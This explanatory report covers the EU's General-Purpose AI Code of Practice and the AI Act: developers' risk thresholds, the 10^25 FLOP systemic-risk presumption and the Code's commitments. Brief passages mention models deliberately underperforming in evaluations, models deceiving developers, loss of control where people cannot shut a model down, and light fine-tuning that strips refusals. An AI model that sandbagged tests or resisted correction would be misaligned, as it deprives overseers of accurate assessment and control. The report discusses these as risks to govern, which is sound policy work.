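# The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and its influence on developers' risk thresholds

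## What is a risk threshold, and how could the EU influence one set elsewhere?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the European Union's AI Act. It is for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Companies that sign up to the chapter on the most capable of these models, which could do harm on a large scale, agree to define risk thresholds. A risk threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer commits to add safeguards, withhold a model or stop developing it. Most developers of the most capable models are American or Chinese, and several had published risk thresholds well before the Code existed. The EU may therefore have changed the thresholds themselves, or only how companies document and report on them.

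### Risk thresholds and safety frameworks

In 2025, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had a risk threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the definition in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. The next threshold, CBRN-4, is the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. For each threshold, Anthropic specifies safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches it.

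To set a threshold like this, a company first works out a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe. It then identifies what a model would have to be able to do to make that path possible, and uses that ability as the threshold. The company tests new models for the ability, and if a model has it, the promised safeguards apply before release and sometimes earlier. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development for those that reach its "Critical" threshold. Each company sets out its thresholds and safeguards in a safety framework, though companies use different names for this document.

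Thresholds with similar wording can represent different levels of risk. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Google DeepMind's first threshold for the same weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources in a way that adds to the expected harm "at severe scale". The text alone doesn't show whether a given model would cross Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's threshold first. The meaning of words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" depends on the tests a company runs and how its staff interpret the results, so a company can change a threshold in practice without changing its wording.

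METR proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. A 2025 post on the AI Futures blog, run by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, describes that first policy. Anthropic named a few routes to catastrophe (misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves and operate on their own), and said what test results would worry it and what precautions would follow. It promised to define the next set of thresholds before any model crossed the current set, and not to train or deploy a model that reached the next level unless it could meet that level's safety requirements. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year.

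In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish protocols of this kind. Four more have joined since. By December 2025, METR had found twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. The most common subjects were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some companies tested for large-scale persuasion or for models that deceive their developers.

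All of this was voluntary, and no outside body enforced it. AI Futures doubted that a company would give up a lucrative release because of a promise in an old document, and noted that Anthropic had already retreated from one of its original commitments. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary, although a few jurisdictions, including the EU, were starting to turn some practices into law.

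### The AI Act, the AI Office and the Code

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by the risk of their use, from banned practices down to chatbots that must identify themselves. The EU's member states and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which sorts models by their capabilities. The EU published the final law on 12 July 2024. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the last of which now take effect in August 2028, but did not change those two dates. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a status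 the law presumes for any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

The AI Office is the unit of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Companies that follow the Code's safety and security chapter send it a Model Report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards. They also send it forecasts of when their models will reach the next threshold, and reports of serious incidents. For the first year, the AI Office could not fine them.

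Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code with advice from industry and civil society. A company can decline to sign and try to show compliance with the Act another way. Signing does not legally establish compliance, because only official European technical standards give a company a presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's researchers note that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models. The Code commits each signatory to define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what its models can do, but the signatory chooses where to set them.

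### How a market can influence companies based elsewhere

The EU has no frontier AI developer, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats France as a borderline case because of Mistral AI, but the estimated computing power behind Mistral's models is below the paper's frontier cutoff. European regulators therefore have little influence where companies train frontier models, but they can set terms for selling those models in the EU.

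The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that EU rules often spread across the world without any treaty or threat. A firm that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and it may then find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. In the de jure version, other governments copy the European law, sometimes because firms that already comply lobby for it so that their domestic competitors face the same costs.

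The de jure Brussels effect has been weak for AI so far. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, singles out Peru as a country with laws on the European model and names only Canada and Brazil as drafting similar ones. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) concludes that the Act's influence abroad better fits a theory in which the EU's law is one approach among several and regulators learn from each other. If the EU has affected American developers' thresholds, it has therefore probably done so mainly through the companies' own decisions.

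*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions for the Brussels effect: a large market, the capacity to regulate, a preference for strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and products or conduct that a firm cannot easily divide between markets. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapted these conditions to AI while the AI Act was still a draft. It predicted a de facto effect "for some" general-purpose models if the final law covered such models, which it now does, and if compliance meant changing a model early in its development.

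Market size favours the EU, at least for now. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 per cent or more. Their estimates, based on spending, software sales and economic output, ranged from 15 to 22 per cent. Those estimates predate ChatGPT, and the EU's influence on a firm depends on how much that firm sells in Europe. Bradford gives the example of an EU directive on scrapping old cars. American carmakers, who sold almost nothing in Europe, largely ignored it, while Korean and Japanese carmakers with many European customers adapted. The leading AI companies are currently closer to the Korean and Japanese position.

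The draft Act was weak on enforcement capacity. The Commission expected each member state to hire between one and 25 people to enforce it, and a 2021 report by an Irish civil liberties group had found that 98 per cent of the major cases referred to Ireland under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, were unresolved. The final Act gives the AI Office supervision of general-purpose models, which removes the problem of slow national regulators but makes supervision depend heavily on a single unit.

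A rule can spread only if it demands more than firms face elsewhere, which makes the argument difficult for risk thresholds. The EU's rules do demand more on some points. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that only the EU places a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The EU is not alone in requiring documentation, since a 2025 Californian law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Code lets each company choose the level of its thresholds. Because there is no European number or capability line that firms could apply worldwide, any effect on the level would have to be indirect, for instance through pressure from the AI Office or comparison with competitors.

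Bradford distinguishes targets of regulation that cannot move, such as consumers, from those that can, such as capital. AI models mostly fall into the first group, because the Act applies to models on the European market wherever they were trained. A developer therefore cannot avoid the Act by moving its data centres, but it can change what it offers to Europeans and when.

The last condition, whether a firm can divide its product between markets, matters most here. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, distinguished legal, technical and economic obstacles to dividing a product, and added that some firms keep to one standard for the sake of their reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung turn the economic part into a comparison of profits outside the EU. A company will sell its EU-compliant product everywhere if

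R(EU) − V(EU) > R(other) − V(other) − F − D

where R(EU) is the revenue from selling the compliant version outside Europe and V(EU) is the cost of compliance that grows with those sales. R(other) and V(other) are the same quantities for a laxer version, F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with that version, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of meeting the EU's own rules appears on neither side, because a company that stays in Europe has to pay it anyway.

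D depends on how early in development the two versions diverge. If compliance requires different training data, the company has to train a second model, and D is very large. If a superficial change is enough, D is close to zero. For example, Tesla met European rules on driver assistance in 2018 with a software update that limited Autopilot in Europe and left cars elsewhere unchanged.

Commentators disagree about which case AI safety rules resemble, and Schwab and colleagues report both positions. One is that AI compliance is easy to divide because the model stays the same across markets and only the paperwork differs, so a company can give full documentation to Europeans and the minimum to everyone else. The proponent of this view makes an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, where safeguards may require changes to the model itself. The other position is that the Code's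 safety measures apply to the model throughout and that separate versions for each market would cost too much, which would make the Code a worldwide baseline for its signatories.

Each argument is right about some parts of the Code. Protecting the European copy of a model from theft achieves little if an identical American copy is exposed. If tests show that a model can help a novice build a weapon, that finding holds in every country. A company could, however, limit a filter that blocks dangerous questions to European users, and a Model Report goes only to the AI Office. The Code is therefore more likely to change security and testing worldwide, while changes to paperwork can be confined to Europe.

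A risk threshold falls somewhere between these cases. Suppose a company adopted a stricter threshold for Europe than for the rest of the world, and a new model crossed only the European one. The company could add safeguards everywhere, and the EU would then have influenced its conduct worldwide. It could instead sell an EU-only version with extra safeguards, or launch elsewhere first and bring the model to Europe once the safeguards were ready. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some AI developers to delay in this way if compliance proved expensive. With an EU-only version or a delayed European launch, users outside Europe would notice no difference.

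A company could also withdraw from the European market, though Bradford thinks firms can rarely afford to. The AI Futures blog post argues that this may change for AI developers as their models approach human-level ability in all areas. The best models would become very expensive to serve to the public, and a company might earn more by using them for its own research. It would then release fewer models in Europe, send fewer reports to the AI Office and have less reason to fear a fine. The post predicts that some habits would still survive, because a company that has built a safety team and studied its threat models has no reason to discard that work. This forecast is more about what companies know and how they are organised than about where they set their thresholds.

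### Five kinds of influence

"Influence on risk thresholds" can mean five things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Kind of influence | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which models a company checks against its thresholds | It starts testing a smaller model that it used to leave out |
| Risks | Which dangers have a threshold | It adds a threshold for harmful manipulation |
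| Form | How the company expresses the threshold | It replaces a general statement of concern with a measurable capability |
| Level | How much capability or risk triggers a commitment | It used to act when a model gave "significant" help with a weapon, and now acts on any measurable help |
| Documentation | What the company writes down, and who receives it | It sends the AI Office a risk assessment that it used to keep to itself |

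A company could change in four of these respects without changing the level of its thresholds. It might test more models for more risks, state its thresholds in measurable terms and send long reports to the EU, and still release every model it would have released before. It could also do the reverse and tighten a threshold without telling anyone.

The Code's influence on the level of a threshold is the hardest to establish. It requires evidence that a company made a threshold stricter after the Code, for reasons traceable to the Code, and would not have done so otherwise. Timing alone is weak evidence, because developers were already revising their frameworks regularly before July 2025 and had other reasons to do so, such as worrying results in their own tests, outside criticism or the Californian law. Better evidence would be a change log that cites the Code, a record of the AI Office objecting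 to an earlier threshold, or signatories tightening their thresholds more than non-signatories did.

This standard could miss some real influence. The Act was public a year before the Code, so a company may have adjusted early. Another may have decided against loosening a threshold because the AI Office was watching, and that decision would not appear in its published framework.

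## Which models does EU law presume to carry systemic risk?

The AI Act directly influences risk thresholds only for models with systemic risk. It identifies these models mainly by training compute, and presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. Companies can contest the presumption for a particular model, and the Commission can designate models trained with less compute as having systemic risk.

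### How a model acquires systemic-risk status

Only a general-purpose model can be classified as carrying systemic risk. The Act defines such a model loosely, as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on a large body of data takes about that much computation. Some models that meet this test still fall outside the rules, such as one trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

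Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless its provider, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market, shows otherwise.

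The definition refers to the most advanced models, so the bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. The Commission confirms in its guidelines that it does not regard the bar as fixed. The 10^25 figure, however, stays the same until someone amends it. The Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the figure was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. Many later complaints about the figure arise because it stays fixed while the bar rises.

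Lawyers can also dispute whether high capability is enough to give a model systemic-risk status. The Act defines systemic risk separately, as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect can come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must meet this definition as well as having high-impact capabilities. Under the Commission's approach, which is simpler to apply, a model has the status as soon as it meets either condition in Article 51, and a company that considers its model harmless must argue for an exemption.

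### Calculating training compute

For large language models of the standard dense type, in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text, the European Commission accepts the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training run. The 6 reflects about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

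A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes out at

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below the figure, so the presumption does not apply. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens comes out at

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is almost four times the figure. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The smaller model could also cross the line without growing, if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

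A company can instead calculate training compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of Nvidia's H100 chip, assuming a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and about half that in practice. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

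A company may use either method if it believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin does not change the result for the two models above, but a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have exceeded the 10^25 threshold.

The Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment. This includes the main training run (pre-training), later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computing used to generate all 100. If it merges several models into one, it has to add up the computing used for each.

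Companies can leave out of a model's total the compute used for safety tests, for research that only informed their staff, for generating synthetic data that anyone can access, and for training a reward model, which scores answers during training. The most important exclusion applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". The student's total does not include the compute used to train the parent.

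### Modified models

The European Commission treats a company that adapts another company's model as the provider of a new model if the adaptation uses more than a third as much compute as training the original did. If the original carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version does too. To reach this threshold with Llama 3.1 405B, a company would need almost 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is equivalent to training it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original's training compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

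The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. It justifies the rule by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will change the model's risks. This implies that the original developer's own risk assessment should cover smaller modifications. Some of these are dangerous, since very little training is enough to make an openly available model stop refusing harmful requests.

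Under the guidelines, the Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life, and it expects the developer to keep its compute estimate up to date. A model that starts below 10^25 FLOP can therefore exceed that threshold later through additional training.

### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the compute condition, or after it knows that the model will. Companies reserve computing capacity well before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training begins and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds 10^25. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a series prepared for the Commission's research centre, also proposed notification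 when a company commits resources to pre-training. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model months before anyone can test it. In the notification, the company must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it reached that figure.

With its notification, the company can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. It might use benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, to show that the model performs well below the best models despite using a lot of compute. The Commission weighs this evidence against how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The company's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

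The company's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it must first send the company a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate an exempted model later on other grounds.

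A company cannot exempt a model from the systemic-risk classification by citing its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with strong filters still poses systemic risks, which the company must keep assessing and reducing. The filters count towards the duty to reduce those risks but do not remove it. Classification therefore depends on a model's capabilities, regardless of how safe the company has made it.

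### Designation below the figure

The Commission can designate a model whose training took less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. As adopted in 2024, the annex lists:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or indicators of it such as cost, duration and energy use
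- the model's types of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out that only one of the seven criteria concerns compute. A small model could in principle qualify because it is unusually popular or has a dangerous speciality.

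*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a specialised model that generates protein designs, partly because of the kind of data it takes in and produces. Training ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold for presuming systemic risk. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. ESM3's main outputs are not among the kinds in the Commission's working test, and the guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as modelling the weather. The Commission would have to accept that biological design is broad enough to count as general. A model relevant to one of the gravest risks in companies' safety frameworks can therefore be difficult to bring under the rules.

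After designation, a company must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it must present new reasons. If a developer should have notified the Commission about a model and did not, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company.

A model must also be on the EU market, which does not always require a public release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that in-house models are out of scope. The Commission's guidelines include a company's internal models if their use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model used only for the company's own research is much less likely to be covered, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. This gap in coverage would grow if companies begin to keep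 their best models for their own research, as the AI Futures blog predicted.

### What the status requires

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other cyberattacks. The Act exempts freely licensed open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they carry systemic risk. The duties on systemic-risk models are why their providers need something like a safety framework.

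The 10^25 figure determines only who has these duties. Suppose two models each took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and tests show that one can guide a novice through making a pathogen while the other cannot. Both have the same status under Article 51, and their compute does not make either one illegal to sell. A capability threshold such as Anthropic's CBRN-3 distinguishes between them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major AI regulatory framework, including the AI Act, has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. Changing the compute figure would therefore affect which models a company must check against its risk thresholds, but not where those thresholds are set.

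### How many models exceed the figure

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public as of early December 2026. The AI Office still has a working view of who is covered. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent formal questions to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, and additional questions to those whose models carry systemic risk.

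In the best public count, Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. It found another 22 that are probably below that threshold but might exceed it. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the present number must be higher. The 33 come from a dozen developers, including the Chinese companies ByteDance and Huawei, the Saudi oil company Aramco and France's Mistral AI. Epoch counts models worldwide, so some may never have been available in the EU.

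Most of the estimates are rough, and Epoch labels only nine of the 33 as high-precision. When a developer had published too little information, Epoch often inferred a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would not bring xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, below the threshold, but it could put Mistral Large, at 1.1 × 10^25, on either side.

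California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, as did a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are above the EU threshold but below California's.

This difference will matter less over time, because training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that, if existing trends continue, there will be about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 projection was 61 in its pessimistic scenario for AI investment and 528 in its optimistic one. Epoch concluded that regulators who rely on compute will have to either deal with a very large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

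### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

A company knows a model's training compute before the model exists, which gives compute a practical advantage over every measure of capability. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that it is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. It correlates with capabilities and risks, companies can quantify it early in development, and outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold also spares small developers, who cannot afford training runs of this size, from having to prove that their models are harmless. They recommend using compute as an initial filter and then examining the selected models more closely. In its guidelines, the European Commission similarly calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities but the most suitable approach for now.

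Verification is weaker in practice than this argument suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that no regulator has an independent technical way to check reported compute or confirm that a company has disclosed every relevant training run. Epoch's margins of error show how little outsiders can infer from a finished model. The AI Office can ask a company for its records, and these should settle most cases because a run of this size leaves invoices and hardware logs. A close case would still depend on the company's own account of what compute it counted.

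A more basic objection is that more compute does not always mean more risk. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer with a commercial interest in the rules, argued this in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a model below 10^25 FLOP today can match one that was above it a few years ago. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, so leaving out a model that only matches an older one isn't necessarily a gap. The threshold would leave a gap if a model matched today's most advanced models with less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

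Distillation makes such models more likely, because a student model can inherit much of a parent's ability while its compute total leaves out the parent's training. The guidelines may limit this gap when both models belong to the same company. They interpret "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. This interpretation does not help when a different company distils the parent, and the Commission would then have to designate the student individually.

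The most serious challenge comes from inference, the computing done when a model is in use. A model can produce a better answer if it reasons at length, or if it makes many attempts and selects the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more computing at inference. The paper offers these figures as a possibility and does not measure them, but it is true that neither the AI Act's presumption nor the former US order counts inference. The Act's presumption does count computing that updates the model after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

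Epoch believes that OpenAI's o1 and o3 exceed 10^25 FLOP because OpenAI probably built them on a frontier model that was already above that threshold. The smaller versions, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below it, although they also reason at length before answering. So far, the presumption seems to have covered the strongest reasoning models and missed some of the smaller ones. Designation could cover the missed models, since the Annex XIII criteria include benchmark results, but the Commission has to designate models one at a time and usually only once there is a model to test.

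The opposite complaint is that the presumption covers too many models. Epoch puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok-3 used about 22 times as much two years later. A new model at GPT-4's level would be far behind the frontier but would still trigger the presumption. The Act lets the developer rebut it, and a developer in this position should have a good case. But it would have to prepare the evidence and carry out the full duties while waiting for a decision, which is a heavier burden for a small company than for Google.

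Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the status. If it is meant to supervise the most advanced models, older and weaker ones should lose it as better ones arrive. If it is meant to identify models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, an existing model does not become less dangerous when better ones arrive. According to the Commission's 2024 document, the danger might decline anyway because society may adapt to more advanced models. Defenders might, for example, repair the software flaws that models of a given ability can find. That argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where defences such as vaccines take much longer to put in place. Companies' own risk thresholds mostly fit the second purpose, since they are based on what a model can help a person do, regardless of what other models can do.

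Researchers have proposed measures that could supplement compute. The Commission's Joint Research Centre released six external studies on classification in October 2025. One report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* combines scores from varied benchmarks into a single capability measure that regulators could use to identify the most advanced models. This would account for efficiency gains and distillation, but it requires a model to test or a reliable forecast, and a developer might tune a model to score lower. Another study proposes measuring a model's reach. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, this could bring more providers under the rules and would require regulators to monitor harms such as bias and misinformation. Those harms differ considerably from the catastrophic risks that most companies'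 safety frameworks address.

### Attempts to change the figure

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a full legislative revision of the Act. Article 51 empowers it to do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The article requires the Commission to use this power when necessary to keep the figure in line with the state of the art, for example as algorithms and hardware improve. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the figure, because models then need less training computation to reach the same ability, while cheaper hardware and larger budgets are reasons to raise it.

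Political pressure has been to raise the threshold. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. Mistral is an obvious beneficiary because both of its models on Epoch's list would fall below 10^26. Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. Erben and colleagues recommended a standing process of regular reviews by regulators and expert groups.

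Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in 2026, did not change the threshold. The European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, which incorporates the law as of 27 July 2026 and marks the Omnibus's changes, still has the figure at 10^25 and shows no amendment to the article. When the Commission gained its enforcement powers six days later, the compute presumption was therefore still the one lawmakers had adopted in 2024.

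## What must a company's risk thresholds look like under the Code?

A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must set measurable risk thresholds for at least four kinds of large-scale harm. It must justify these thresholds to the AI Office and hold back any model whose risks it has not found acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) arranges these duties in ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. Commitments 1 to 7 govern how a company sets and applies its thresholds. The others concern staff responsibilities, serious incidents and record-keeping.

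The company must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps. It describes its method in a safety framework, which covers all its models, and gives the results for each model in a Model Report. Throughout a model's life it also runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in the framework, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute or when more users get access. If the results are worrying, it must look more closely and, if necessary, repeat the full assessment.

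### Identifying and analysing the risks

Under Commitment 2, the company begins with five broad types of risk, which concern health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society at large. From these it lists particular dangers, drawing on the Code's examples, which range from major accidents to the concentration of power. It keeps the ones that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The company has considerable discretion here because it judges for itself whether a danger is specific to the most advanced models and could spread at scale.

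It has no such discretion over four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain or much more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
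- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

In July 2025, no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks on the Code's list, according to *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code's drafts. The list is therefore the most direct way for the Code to give a company a new threshold.

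*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension in the negotiations over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers, as these four risks do, or give other harms equal weight. The final list mostly reflects the concerns of AI safety researchers, and fundamental rights appear in it only under manipulation. A company that concludes its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, for instance, does not need a threshold for it.

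For each risk on its list, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Commitment 3 then requires it to gather background information, test the model, analyse the paths to harm, estimate the risk and keep monitoring the model after release. Testers must draw out as much of the model's ability as a real attacker could, which may mean giving it tools, more computing time or extra training. They must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

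The company must then estimate both the probability and the severity of each harm. Papadatos regards this as a major advance because companies had typically only compared test results with capability thresholds, without estimating the risk itself. A company can give its estimate as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate", which an outsider would find hard to check or to compare with another company's estimate.

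### Measure 4.1: deciding what is acceptable

The Code's main rules on risk thresholds are in Measure 4.1, which requires a company to define "acceptance criteria", the rules by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable. These criteria must include systemic risk tiers for the four specified risks. For any other risk, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

A company must base its tiers on what the model can do, though it may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. A tier defined only as "a 1 per cent annual chance of a mass-casualty attack" would therefore not be enough. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), older safety-critical industries usually judge acceptability by the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas AI developers generally use capability as a proxy. The Code also requires developers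 to estimate likelihood and severity, but they need not derive their tiers from those estimates.

The tiers must also be measurable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, shows how a company might make them so. Its cyber tier is meant to capture models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. A model reaches the tier when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

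Biological weapons are harder to treat in this way because nobody can safely run a conclusive test. METR's tier concerns expert-level guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. As a practical test, the template compares a model's benchmark scores with those of three 2025 models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose developers had taken precautions in case the models had reached similar thresholds. A company that adopted this definition would rely on its competitors' judgement of where the danger starts. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe any of the template's tier definitions and that the safeguards it lists may be insufficient.

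The Code requires at least one tier above the model's current abilities. Otherwise, once a company's model had passed the highest tier, a more capable model could not trigger any further commitments. In METR's example, a company whose models have already reached the biological tier has to add a second, higher one, perhaps for models that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme. The company decides how far apart to set the tiers.

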